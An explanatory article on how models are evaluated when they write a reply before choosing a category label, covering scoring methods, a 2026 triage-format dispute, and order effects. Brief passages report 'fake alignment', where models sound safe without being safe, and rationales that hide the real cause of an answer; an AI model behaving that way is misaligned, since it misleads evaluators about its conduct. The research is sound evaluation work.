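# Asking a language model to respond before it chooses a label in multiple-choice evaluations

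## What does it mean to ask for a response first and a label second?

In a "respond-then-label" evaluation, a language model first writes its reply to a user in its own words, then picks which of a few listed categories the reply belongs to. A language model is a computer system that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers evaluate how it behaves by sending it a fixed set of prompts and scoring or sorting the replies. Many evaluations use multiple-choice questions because a program can count option labels more easily than paragraphs. People who use chatbots mostly get paragraphs, though, so some evaluators ask for both a written reply and a label.

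### From the next token to an answer

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The system draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again from the longer text. So when a model responds before it chooses a label, it predicts the label from its response as well as the prompt, rather than from the prompt alone.

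Next-token probabilities can give an answer before the model has written anything. To classify the sentence "I like Jackie Chan", Jurafsky and Martin give a model an unfinished line about the sentence's sentiment, compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token, and choose the more probable one.

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, define a multiple-choice question as a question plus a set of choices. One choice is the correct ("gold") answer, and the others are distractors, which are plausible but wrong. They trace the format to a reading test that Frederick Kelley devised in Kansas in 1914, and its later popularity to automatic scoring. A test of a model's conduct uses the same format but usually has no answer key. It measures how often the model does each of the listed things, so the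 result is a share for each category, not a percentage correct.

There are two ways to read the model's choice. In first-token scoring, the evaluator ends the prompt with something like "Answer:", looks up the probability of each label at that position and takes the largest. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, write it as

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C} P(c \mid q, C, t_0)$$

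where $q$ is the question, $C$ the set of choices and $t_0$ the closing "Answer:". Suppose A gets 0.10, B gets 0.40, C gets 0.05 and D gets 0.15. The score is B, even though 0.30 of the probability lies on tokens that are not labels at all. Those other tokens can matter. As Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, point out, a model with chat training may open with "Sure", or with a refusal, and the likeliest label at the first position need not be the one that its text would have arrived at.

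In text scoring, the model writes a response, and a program or a second model then extracts the answer. A simple program can search for a pattern such as "The answer is: B". *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, a study of video understanding, includes a prompt instructing the extracting model to prefer an explicitly stated final answer and to return "none" if the text contains no valid option. Extraction gets harder as the format of the text becomes less constrained. Molfese and colleagues compared pattern search with human readers on the output of eight small models (1 to 8 billion parameters). Agreement, on a chance-corrected scale where 100 is perfect, was 97.9 when the prompt fixed the answer's format and 84.3 when the models were prompted to reason first. Asking for the label in a separate slot after the prose avoids much of this searching.

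### One item, three formats

Take an invented item. A user asks for a letter that threatens to report their landlord for tax fraud, and mentions having no proof. The evaluator has listed four categories for what a model might do:

- A: writes it as asked
- B: writes it without the threat
- C: asks a question first
- D: declines

An evaluator can put the same question to a model in three formats. In the label-only format, the model chooses a category without writing any visible text first. In the respond-then-label format, it writes its reply to the user and then assigns that reply to a category. In open-ended grading, it only writes a reply, and a judge (a person or another model) categorises or scores it.

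| Format | What the tested model sees | What it writes | Who picks the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | the user's request and the four categories | "B" | the tested model |
| Respond-then-label | the user's request and, before or after replying, the four categories | a reply to the user, then "B" | the tested model |
| Open-ended grading | the user's request | a reply to the user | a judge |

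Evaluators enforce label-only in different ways. One prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) instructs the model to select an answer immediately, without reasoning through the question. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, instead restrict the vocabulary so that the model can produce only a short structured record containing one valid option. The definition includes the word "visible" because reasoning models generate text before their visible output. They do this whatever the format, as Ahnert and colleagues note of their own methods, so such a model may generate several hundred words that the evaluator didn't request before it outputs a bare "B".

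The same team also built a method very close to respond-then-label. The model first answers with no restriction on its output, and the researchers then prompt the same model to classify that answer under the question's options. They wanted to simulate how particular people would answer political surveys, and they judged the simulation against those people's actual answers, so their results are only indirect evidence of how a model treats a user.

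*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing conduct. The researchers sorted replies into compliance, refusal and partial refusal, in which the model does what the user asked but adds a disclaimer, ethical remarks or elements of refusal. A keyword filter caught most of the outright refusals. For the remaining replies, they used "the respective LLM" with a few worked examples, which suggests that each model sorted its own replies. A category that the tested model gives its own reply is a self-label, the one part of respond-then-label that open-ended grading lacks.

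### A reply is not a rationale

Not all text before a label is a reply. Here is a reply to the landlord request:

> I've left out the tax accusation because it could cause trouble for you without proof. Here's a version you can send: "Dear Mr Hale, I have paid my rent in full every month this year. Please send me a written receipt for each payment by the 30th."

And here is a rationale for the same label:

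> The user has no proof, so a letter accusing the landlord of tax fraud could be defamatory. Declining outright would leave the user with nothing. The best option is B.

The reply and the rationale both lead to B, but only the reply, which is written for the user, contains a letter to a landlord. An evaluator can read the letter to check that the threat is really gone. If the letter had ended with "I am sure the tax office would take an interest", it would contain a veiled threat, and B would be a doubtful label for it. The rationale only gives reasons why B is the best option, so the evaluator has no letter to check, and the model might still write something else when a user asked for one.

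Balepur and colleagues recommend a format that shows the difference from another side. In what they call Explanation MCQA, a model picks an option and justifies the pick. Their example asks what heat, light and sound are all forms of; the model picks "fuel" and then writes a justification according to which all three are forms of energy. For a test of knowledge that is useful material, since a grader can see that the model had the fact and missed the option. It is still a rationale. (On a plain question of fact the two kinds of text can nearly coincide, because "energy, since heat is thermal energy" would serve a curious user just as well. They come apart where the reply does something, such as drafting or refusing.)

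Rationales and replies are easy to confuse in practice because both can go in the same field. One method that Ahnert and colleagues tested produces a structured record with two fields, "reasoning" followed by "answer_option". The reasoning field accepts any string. A model instructed to reason will probably write a rationale there, while a model instructed to answer the user there will write a reply. The design is respond-then-label only if the field holds a reply, and the software that reads the record cannot distinguish a reply from a rationale.

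### What the evaluator keeps

A label-only format gives the evaluator one label per run, or a probability for each label if the evaluator can read those. The probabilities can show that D came close to B, but they don't show how the model would have acted. In the landlord case, the evaluator doesn't know what letter the model would have written or how firmly it would have declined. Medical triage tests, where a model has to decide how urgently a patient needs care, also lose information this way, because no single-letter answer can express advice such as "see a doctor tomorrow, tonight if the pain spreads". *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes a forced single-letter answer as turning a graded recommendation into a single token, and finds that results differ between formats.

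In open-ended grading, the evaluator keeps the whole reply, and the tested model never sees the list of categories, so the list can't influence what it writes. However, the evaluator has to trust a judge to classify the reply, and has no record of how the model itself would have classified it.

Respond-then-label gives the evaluator a reply and the model's own label for it from the same run, so anyone who doubts the label can check it against the reply. However, it adds a request to the conversation that no ordinary user would make. If the categories are shown before the model replies, they may also influence the reply. The label is still the tested model's interpretation of its own reply, which is weaker evidence than the reply itself.

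In all three formats, the list of categories can leave out information. Suppose the model drafts a letter without the threat and also asks whether the user has kept any bank records. This reply fits both B and C, but in a forced choice, where the model must answer with one of the listed options, it can report only one. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a study of how models handle ambiguous questions, avoids this by prompting its judge to mark refusing, asking for clarification and answering separately, so one reply can count as both an answer and a clarifying question. If the model instead explains how to report suspected tax fraud and drafts nothing, none of the four categories fits. The judge in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) matches a free-text answer to the option nearest in meaning, and returns "none" if no option is a reasonable match. An evaluator could also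 allow a self-label to include several categories or to be "none".

### Where the order comes from

Having a model write first and choose second became a standard technique in 2022, for reasons that had little to do with observing conduct. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) prompted models twice so that they would get more answers right. The first prompt was the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote out some reasoning. The second prompt contained the first prompt, the reasoning and a closing phrase to draw out the answer, which for multiple-choice questions was "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". A program then took the first capital letter in the model's reply as its answer.

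The accuracy of one large model of the time rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder GSM8K. On the multiple-choice questions of CommonsenseQA, it fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. So even for accuracy, the benefit depended on the task. Intermediate steps help most with arithmetic, which is very different from the landlord letter.

Kojima and colleagues adapted a method from earlier that year, in which Wei and colleagues put worked examples with written-out steps into the prompt. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) traces the idea back to work from 2017 and 2021 that generated steps in ordinary language for arithmetic problems. In 2025, Molfese and colleagues wrote that most models are prompted to produce free text before they select an answer.

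In that tradition, the text before the answer is intermediate work, valued for the answer it leads to. Respond-then-label keeps the same order, but the evaluator mainly wants to observe the text and uses the label to make it easier to count. This use draws partly on a second group of researchers, who had argued that evaluators who put survey questions to models should look at open-ended answers. Ahnert and colleagues credit this group as the inspiration for their two-step method.

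The design has no standard name. Ahnert and colleagues call their version Open-Ended Classification, and *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* describes its procedure as a classification task in two steps. Readers looking for examples therefore have to identify them by their procedure, checking who the first text is for and which model picks the label.

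## How far can a forced label differ from what the model says in prose?

In 2024, two groups of researchers reported that a model's bare label often differs from what it writes in prose, so evaluators who only count labels can miss what the model would tell a user. In a 2026 dispute over a medical test, three models rarely got one case right when answering by letter but always got it right in prose. On a larger set of cases from the same dispute, prose answers scored worse than letter answers.

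### Two warnings from 2024

Wang and colleagues compared the answer from first-token scoring with the answer in the text the model then wrote. They tested six chat models: Llama 2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. The main test used 414 survey questions on public issues, and each model answered every question ten times with the options in different orders. The researchers trained a classifier to find the chosen option in the text, and it was right on 99% of its test responses.

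The smallest Llama 2 model's text answer differed from its first-token answer 66.2% of the time, while the largest model's differed 13.3% of the time. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, since the smallest model declined to answer about half of the questions, but a considerable share had nothing to do with refusing. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the smallest model's two answers differed 51.4% of the time, and its accuracy was 41.0% by text and 34.9% by first token. Scoring by text did not help the model on moral scenarios, one of the 57 subjects, because it refused every question and so got none right.

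Changing the prompt's instructions also easily changed first-token answers. The largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time when the instructions contained a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", compared with 32.1% when they told it to start with a single letter.

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) followed this up on MMLU with four models. The models' first-token and text answers disagreed at rates from 10.2% (Mistral 7B) to 56.8% (Gemma 7B). When the researchers reordered the options and added typing errors, text answers varied less than first-token answers for every model except Mistral, where the two were about equally stable. Part of the problem was that Gemma usually began with "Answer:", so its letter came at the third token. Reading the probabilities there helped slightly, but the text answers were still more stable.

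Both papers compare two readings of the same response to a multiple-choice prompt. A mismatch therefore shows that the evaluator read the label too early, but not what the model would have told a user who listed no options. An evaluator can avoid reading the label too early by letting the model write out its letter first.

Wang, Teng and colleagues (2024), in *Fake Alignment*, came closer to measuring what a user would get. They tested 14 chat models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early Claude, and open models of 6 to 33 billion parameters from families such as Qwen, Vicuna and InternLM. They wrote safety questions on five topics, including privacy and legality, and gave each question to the models in two forms. One question asks whether the model would keep a lost wallet or try to return it. In the open form, the model answers freely and GPT-4 judges whether the answer is safe. In the multiple-choice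 form, the prompt also contains one acceptable answer and one harmful answer, and the model must choose the better one.

All 14 models scored higher on open questions than on multiple choice, averaging about 95% and 51%. GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped only from 100% to 96%, but Baichuan2-13B dropped from 100% to 45% and MOSS-SFT from 95% to 11%. The researchers concluded that many models had learned how a safe answer sounds without learning what makes it safe, which they called fake alignment. They also found that the same models averaged 81.5% on 100 open science questions and 76.2% in multiple choice, so most of them could handle the format. When the researchers trained ChatGLM2 and MOSS-SFT on the acceptable answers, both reached 100% on the open questions, but ChatGLM2's multiple-choice score rose by only 12 percentage points and MOSS-SFT's fell by 4.

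The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring rule. A model passed a multiple-choice safety question only if it chose correctly in every order of the options. With two options in two orders, a model that guesses would pass about a quarter of the questions, and a model that always picks the first option would pass none. Four of the 14 models scored about 25% or less, which may reflect a preference for a position rather than for harmful answers. That explanation fits Baichuan2-13B less well, since its score of 45% is well above guessing but far below 100%. The researchers describe this scoring rule only for the safety questions, so the science questions don't control for its effect.

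The multiple-choice task also differs from the open one because it tests the model's judgement of which of two texts written by someone else is better. A model could fail this test and still give users safe replies. In the landlord item, by contrast, the model chooses a category to describe what it would do itself.

### The triage claim

The most detailed comparison of letter choices with prose answers comes from medical triage. Triage tests have reference answers and measure the quality of advice, so they are only indirectly relevant to tests of conduct. They are useful here because researchers have given the same cases to much more capable models in several formats.

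The dispute began with *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which Ramaswamy and colleagues published in the journal *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI had launched the month before, on 60 short patient cases, or vignettes. Each vignette came in 16 variants, which changed details such as the patient's race or whether relatives played down the symptoms. That made 960 responses. The tool had to choose one of four levels:

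- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

The tool chose a level below D in 51.6% of its responses to emergencies. Clinicians call this under-triage. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the study did not reflect typical use, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks*.

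The percentage comes from very few cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* points out that only four of the 60 vignettes have D as their sole acceptable answer. Two describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. One of each pair includes measurements, and the other gives only symptoms and history. Each vignette has 16 variants, which gives 64 responses, and 33 of those fell below D. The asthma pair accounts for 28 of the 33.

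The prompt asked for a plain-language explanation of up to 150 words, then one letter, then a confidence percentage. It also told the model to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. The format therefore forces a choice but also includes an explanation. It is fairly close to respond-then-label, except that the prompt gives the model the four options before it writes the explanation. The explanation can still conflict with the letter. DHInsights (2026), a trade publication, described a case of early respiratory failure from the original study in which the tool identified the danger in its explanation but advised waiting.

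### The first replication: one case, 0% or 100%

*Evaluation format* contains two replications. ChatGPT Health was not available in the researchers' region, so they used general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The first replication used 17 new cases that language models wrote under a physician's direction. Five models received these cases both in the exam-style format and as ordinary patient messages, which they answered in free text. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam-style format and 70.1% with ordinary messages. The ordinary messages omitted both the answer format and the system prompt (background instructions to the model), so this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

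The researchers then tested the asthma case alone, changing only the form of the answer, with 25 runs per model and format. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in 4 runs (16%), Gemini 3 Flash in 6 (24%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended emergency care in all 25 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats. In a smaller test, the researchers added the other parts of the original prompt one at a time, including the word limit and the ban on clarifying questions, and none had a comparably large effect.

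A gap of that size on identical content is hard to attribute to chance, but it comes from one invented case, and the pattern across models did not hold on the real one. On the original symptoms-only asthma vignette, with the exact original prompt, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in all 16 variants, although it had mostly failed when answering by letter on the invented case. Claude Opus 4.6, which had never failed on the invented case, chose the emergency option in only 7 of the 16.

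### The second replication: the direction reverses

The second replication used the basic versions of the 60 original vignettes. Six models answered them: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, and the same two Claude and two Gemini models. For two of the four conditions, the researchers had a language model rewrite each vignette as a patient might put it, without adding or removing any facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight of them.

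| Condition | Message | Form of the answer | Accuracy, 60 vignettes | Under-triage, 4 emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact structured | original wording | explanation, letter, confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Source-stripped original | original wording | free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Natural forced letter | patient-style rewrite | one letter, no explanation | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Natural free text | patient-style rewrite | free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

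Accuracy is the share of answers within the range that the original study accepts, which covers two neighbouring levels for 24 of the vignettes. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 acted as judges and assigned a letter to each free-text answer. The table gives the average across the two judges.

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same patient message and differ only in the form of the answer. The forced letter scored 5.7 points higher than free text (p = 0.0001). With the original wording, free text made little difference to overall accuracy but roughly doubled under-triage on the four emergencies.

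The answers also differed in both directions, which the averages don't show. By the first judge's labels, the letter was right and the prose was wrong in 68 of the 720 matched pairs of answers, and the reverse was true in 22. Some of these differences must be ordinary variation, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on a second run.

The pattern across models changed again. The two Claude models, which had done equally well in both formats on the invented asthma case, now scored 8 and 10 points higher with a forced letter than in free text. The two Gemini models, which had done badly with a forced letter on that case, now scored within 2 points of their free-text results. Neither replication is enough to conclude that a particular model generally does badly when it must answer with a letter.

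The researchers give several reasons why the two replications disagree. The first used different cases, and it removed the system prompt together with the answer format. They put the most weight on how prose answers were converted to letters. In the first replication's asthma case, the models explicitly told the patient to seek emergency care, so a judge had little room to choose anything but the top level. Much of the prose in the second replication was harder to assign to a level.

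None of the four under-triage rates is directly comparable with the original 51.6%, which pools all 16 variants. On the basic versions alone, ChatGPT Health chose a level below D for one of the four emergencies. The 50% in the table comes from different models and a different format, although it is close to the original figure.

### Why "be seen today" became a C

The symptoms-only DKA vignette shows how free-text answers lost points. In their free-text answers to the rewritten message, the models consistently told the patient that this looked like DKA, and to check their glucose and ketones now and get seen today. They also told the patient to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or if they couldn't check.

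This advice falls between two letters on the scale, C (a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) and D (the emergency department now). The researchers had told the judges to score the main recommendation and ignore what the model advised in case things got worse. That left the advice to be seen today, which the judges usually scored as C. The first judge scored 3 of the 12 answers as D, and the second scored 6 as D. When the researchers added a demand for a single letter to the same message, the models chose D in all 12 runs.

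The same thing happened across the emergencies. The two judges gave 96 labels to the 48 free-text answers on the rewritten emergency vignettes. Half of those labels were C, one level below D, and none were lower. No answer told a patient with an emergency to wait for weeks or stay at home.

C was not obviously the wrong label, or even bad advice. A physician who did not know the judges' labels read two of these answers, labeled both C, and considered that level appropriate and safe. The vignette is also open to question because it keeps the original D from a fuller case but omits that case's laboratory values.

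Overall, the two judges disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text answers to the rewritten messages, but they disagreed much more often on borderline advice. The models gave six free-text answers to the original wording of the symptoms-only DKA case. One judge found D in one of these answers and the other found it in five, so changing the judge alone could move the measured success rate for this case from 17% to 83%.

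The model often gave conditional advice, and not only in the emergencies. In 60% of the free-text answers, it made more urgent care depend on something it didn't know, such as a glucose reading or whether a symptom came back. On the four emergencies, 34 of 48 answers did this. About 37% of all the answers asked the patient a direct question. These figures are approximate because the researchers counted with keyword searches. In a real conversation, the patient would reply and the model could revise its advice, but the test stopped after the first answer and scored it as final.

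Adding a category for answers that don't commit would probably not fix this. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a benchmark on respiratory questions, includes a "no explicit recommendation" outcome, but only 1.3% to 4.0% of responses from three models fell into it. An answer like "Be seen today, but go now if your glucose is high" contains a recommendation, so a judge would still have to choose a letter for it.

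### Did the advice change, or only the scoring?

The researchers say the main weakness of their comparison is that each format elicits a new response. When a model writes "be seen today" in one run and "D" in another, requiring a letter may have led it to recommend the emergency department instead. Or the model may have made the same recommendation in both runs but labeled it D where the judges labeled it C. The measured gap combines both effects. Scoring also differs by design, because a program reads the letters directly while a judge has to classify the prose.

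The study has no respond-then-label condition, which could separate the two. In that condition, the model would answer the patient first, then see the four levels and choose one. A judge would label the same reply without seeing the model's choice.

Let $a_L$ be the accuracy of the forced letters, $a_S$ the accuracy of the self-labels, and $a_J$ the accuracy of the judge's labels. Then

$$a_L - a_J = (a_L - a_S) + (a_S - a_J)$$

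The left-hand side is the measured gap, 84.4 − 78.7 = 5.7 points. The first bracket on the right compares the letter the model chose without writing a reply with the letter it chose after writing one, so a change of recommendation would appear here. The second bracket compares the model's and the judge's labels for the same text, so any difference comes from how they label the advice.

If the models' labels for their own prose scored 84%, nearly all of the gap would come from scoring. The models would be giving much the same advice in both formats, and the judges would be placing it lower on the scale than the models do. If those labels scored 79%, they would mostly match the judges' labels, and the forced choice would have produced a different recommendation from the prose. For the DKA vignette, an evaluator could check which label each model gives its own "get seen today".

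Because the levels come after the reply, $a_J$ describes the same kind of text as in the free-text condition, and the replies should differ from the existing ones only by chance. New replies might not be needed, because the researchers have released their raw outputs. Anyone with access to the same model versions could continue each of the 720 conversations with a request for a label.

The second bracket isolates the difference in scoring only if the self-label describes the reply. A model might instead choose D because the symptoms look like an emergency, regardless of what it has just written, and the bracket would then also include a change in its answer. A reader can look for such cases by comparing each label with its reply.

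The exact structured condition already produces an explanation and a letter in one run, but it is a poor substitute. The explanation may not contain a recommendation that a judge could label, and the model writes it with the levels already in the prompt. The researchers scored only the letter.

A small extension, with one run per case, used a different set of categories. A longer instruction told the models to separate how serious a condition might be from how urgently someone must see the patient, then choose between the emergency department, urgent care, a routine appointment and self-care. "Urgent care" seems to match "be seen today" better than "within 24 to 48 hours" does. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% with this prompt, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 66.7%, well below its results in the main conditions. The categories and the instruction changed together, so it's unclear which affected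 the scores.

### Where the format acts inside a model

A third study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), looks for the effect in the model's internal activity. It used the same 60 vignettes with three open-weight models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect: Gemma 3 with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B. The researchers considered two explanations. A list of options might change how the model processes the case, or it might change only how the model turns the case into an answer.

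The direction of the effect differed between the models. With patient-style messages, the smaller Gemma model was right 55.0% of the time when it answered with a letter and 71.7% in free text. The larger Gemma model did worse in free text, falling from 81.7% to 71.7%. Qwen3-8B was also 6.7 points lower in free text, but with 60 cases that difference could easily be chance.

The smaller model's problem depended on which letter stood for which of the four levels of care. In 14 cases it was right only in free text, usually because it chose the letter B when C was correct. The researchers then tried all 23 other ways of assigning the letters. Averaged over these, accuracy by letter rose to 69.8%, about the same as in free text. The model had no general bias toward B, since its choices mostly followed the content of the options when the letters moved, so the problem came from something about the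 original pairing. Testing only that pairing would have shown a 17-point advantage for free text, most of which disappears when the letters are reassigned. Reassignment changed little for the other two models, which remained about 5 to 7 points more accurate by letter than in free text.

To see where the formats diverge, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features that each respond to a particular kind of text. They picked out features that respond to medical content. These were active while the model processed the patient's description, whether or not a list of options followed. At the last token before the letter, where the model selects its answer, they were inactive in all 60 cases. In the two Gemma models, the features with the largest direct influence on the letter were ones that are most active on the answer instructions.

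These models process text from left to right, so an instruction that comes after the patient's description can't change how the model processed that description. Part of the similarity is therefore guaranteed. The researchers acknowledge this and ran further checks to separate it from their other results.

They also trained simple classifiers to predict from the models' internal activity whether a case was an emergency. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.95 or more on the patient's description in both formats. Scores were lower at the point of answering: 0.87 by letter and 0.88 in free text for the smaller Gemma model, 0.84 and 0.80 for the larger one, and about 0.5 in both formats for Qwen. Urgency was therefore harder to detect just before the answer, but the drop was about the same in both formats, so it can't by itself explain why letters and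 prose give different results.

The evidence favours the second explanation, that the format affects the answer rather than how the model processes the case, but this evidence is correlational. When the researchers switched off or adjusted format-related features in the smaller Gemma model, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed.

Few of these models' answers counted as conditional advice under a stricter definition, which required both judges to find that the answer didn't settle on one level. The larger Gemma model gave four such answers, Qwen gave two and the smaller Gemma model gave none. The 60% in the other study came from larger models and a keyword search that counted any conditional step up in care, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

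### No general direction

These results don't support a general rule that forced labels make models look worse or better. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also cite work in which multiple-choice tests overstated models' ability, because the models beat physicians on questions about fictional medicine by picking up on shallow cues in the options.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) summarises a similar disagreement in research on opinions and values. It reports that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that survey answers drift towards random choice after researchers correct for the order and labelling of the options, that Kabir and colleagues found that cultural leanings became stronger without fixed options, and that Moore and colleagues found that models were fairly consistent across the two formats. The three studies measured different things, so all of their findings may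 be right.

Didenko and colleagues also report a result from a study called STONIC, which compared the values models express in a 40-item questionnaire with those in their free-text responses to concrete situations. The median correlation between the two rankings within a model was 0.04, based on 14 cases, which is almost no relationship. For this reason, they used a single format in their own benchmark, where every item offers two defensible courses of action and the model picks one. Its rankings of models therefore apply to choices between two options, and may not carry over to what the same models write when a user asks for advice.

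## How does writing the reply first change the label?

The same model can choose B at a different rate when it first writes a reply to the user than when it answers with only a letter, because its label then depends partly on which reply it happened to write.

### Adding up over replies

Let $q$ be the question, $r$ a reply and $\ell$ a label. In a label-only format, the model samples the label from $P(\ell \mid q)$. In respond-then-label, it samples a reply from $P(r \mid q)$ and then a label from $P(\ell \mid q, r)$. To get the overall chance of a label, multiply the chance of each reply by the chance of the label after that reply, and add up the results:

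$$P_{\text{reply first}}(\ell \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(\ell \mid q, r)$$

Here is the sum for label B in the landlord item, with invented numbers:

| What the reply does | Share of replies | Chance of label B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: writes the letter as asked | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| B: writes it without the threat | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| C: asks a question first | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
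| D: declines | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.51 |

The model labels its reply B in 51% of runs, close to the true 50%, partly because two kinds of labeling error nearly cancel out. The table doesn't determine how often the same model would choose B in a label-only format, which might be 30% of the time or 80%.

No evaluator can add up a label's probability over every possible text, as *Language Model Cascades* (2022) notes about reasoning that comes before an answer. In practice, the evaluator runs the model many times and counts the labels. The paper also describes a common shortcut, which is to use only the most likely text. If the most likely reply to the landlord request is a letter without the threat, this shortcut gives B a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.51 and leaves out the fifth of runs in which the model writes the threat.

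### Why the two rates can differ

The probability a language model gives a label straight after the question can differ from the probability found by summing over the replies it might write first. The first is a prediction about text in which a letter immediately follows the question. The second combines predictions about replies with predictions about the letters that follow them. The two would be equal if one consistent probability distribution covered both replies and labels, but training doesn't force them to match. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses separate symbols for the probability of an answer summed over reasoning texts and its probability with no reasoning.

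*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) explains when writing intermediate steps gives better estimates. Suppose a model has to describe the climate of France's capital. Pages about France name the capital and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages connect France directly to an oceanic climate. If the model first writes "the capital of France is Paris", it can use two links it has seen often.

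They proved this for a simple case, a chain of variables in which the training data contains only neighbouring pairs. For two variables further apart, the direct estimate is no better than a uniform guess, while an estimate through the variables in between keeps part of the true relationship. They also trained small models on artificial data, and intermediate steps helped only when the data had this local structure.

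Something similar may apply to a model's behavior. Training text probably contains many requests followed by replies, but very few followed by a letter classifying an unwritten reply. If so, a model should be better at writing its usual reply and then classifying it than at predicting the category directly. However, this extrapolates from artificial data, and a model may also have learned from examples how an assistant is supposed to label such requests.

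### What changes if the label comes first

An evaluator could collect the same reply and label in the opposite order. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, write out both orders for models that drive cars and control robots. In this section's notation, they are

$$P(r, \ell \mid q) = P(r \mid q)\, P(\ell \mid q, r) \qquad \text{(reply first)}$$

$$P(r, \ell \mid q) = P(\ell \mid q)\, P(r \mid q, \ell) \qquad \text{(label first)}$$

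When the label comes first, the model chooses it before there is a reply to influence the choice. The label can then influence the reply. A model that has just output D will probably write a refusal to match, even if it would usually have drafted the letter.

Text that comes before a decision can greatly affect it. When Lin and colleagues replaced a driving model's written reasoning with incorrect reasoning but kept the camera image the same, the model's score for navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. They also found that models trained to decide first and explain afterwards did better than models trained to reason first. Because the models were trained differently, that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order.

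In arithmetic, putting the answer first greatly reduces accuracy. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, prompted Qwen2.5-7B to write its answer either before or after its working. With the answer first, it solved about 23% of the GSM8K problems, and its accuracy fell by up to 67% relative to writing the working first. LLaDA, a diffusion model, lost at most 14%. Diffusion models revise the whole text in parallel, so they can settle the working before the answer even when the answer appears first. The argument about order applies to models that write from left to right.

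On tasks with less calculation, the direction of the effect is less predictable. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) gave two 7-billion-parameter models questions about images. They kept the prompt the same and changed only the order of the answer and explanation fields in the output. Before any extra training, one model, Qwen-VL, gave the same answer in both orders 58.1% to 91.5% of the time, depending on the task. When it had to notice that a statement contradicted an image, it scored 79.2 with the explanation first and 52.1 with the answer first. Putting the explanation first raised the score by 29 percentage points on one caption-matching task and lowered it by 27 on another.

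Liang and colleagues interpret disagreement between the two orders as evidence that explanations don't drive the model's answers. That interpretation is doubtful, since an explanation that drives the answer should also change the result when it moves to the front. The results do show that swapping the two fields can change the label, so evaluators need to check which field the model actually writes first. *Multimodal Structured Generation* (2024) describes an older version of a software library that sorted fields alphabetically. It would have put a "label" field before a "reply" field, whatever order the evaluator had specified. The researchers added numbers to the field names to get the order they wanted, but later versions of the library made this unnecessary.

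### Does the earlier text explain the label?

Text that comes before a label can influence it, but may not in a given case. If the model in the landlord item chose B with probability 0.51 after every reply, including refusals, the total probability of B would still be 0.51, but the reply would have no effect on the label. Label counts alone can't distinguish this case from the one in the table.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a prompt to an answer, one that goes through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. Researchers can test whether a model uses its reasoning by changing the reasoning and seeing if the answer changes. An evaluator could test replies the same way, by replacing the drafted letter with a refusal and checking whether the label changes from B to D.

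Most of the research concerns rationales. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models often follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning, and later researchers found the same, according to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes evidence that reordering the options of a multiple-choice question can change the answer while the stated reasoning stays the same. In such cases, the model chose its answer for some reason other than those given in the rationale.

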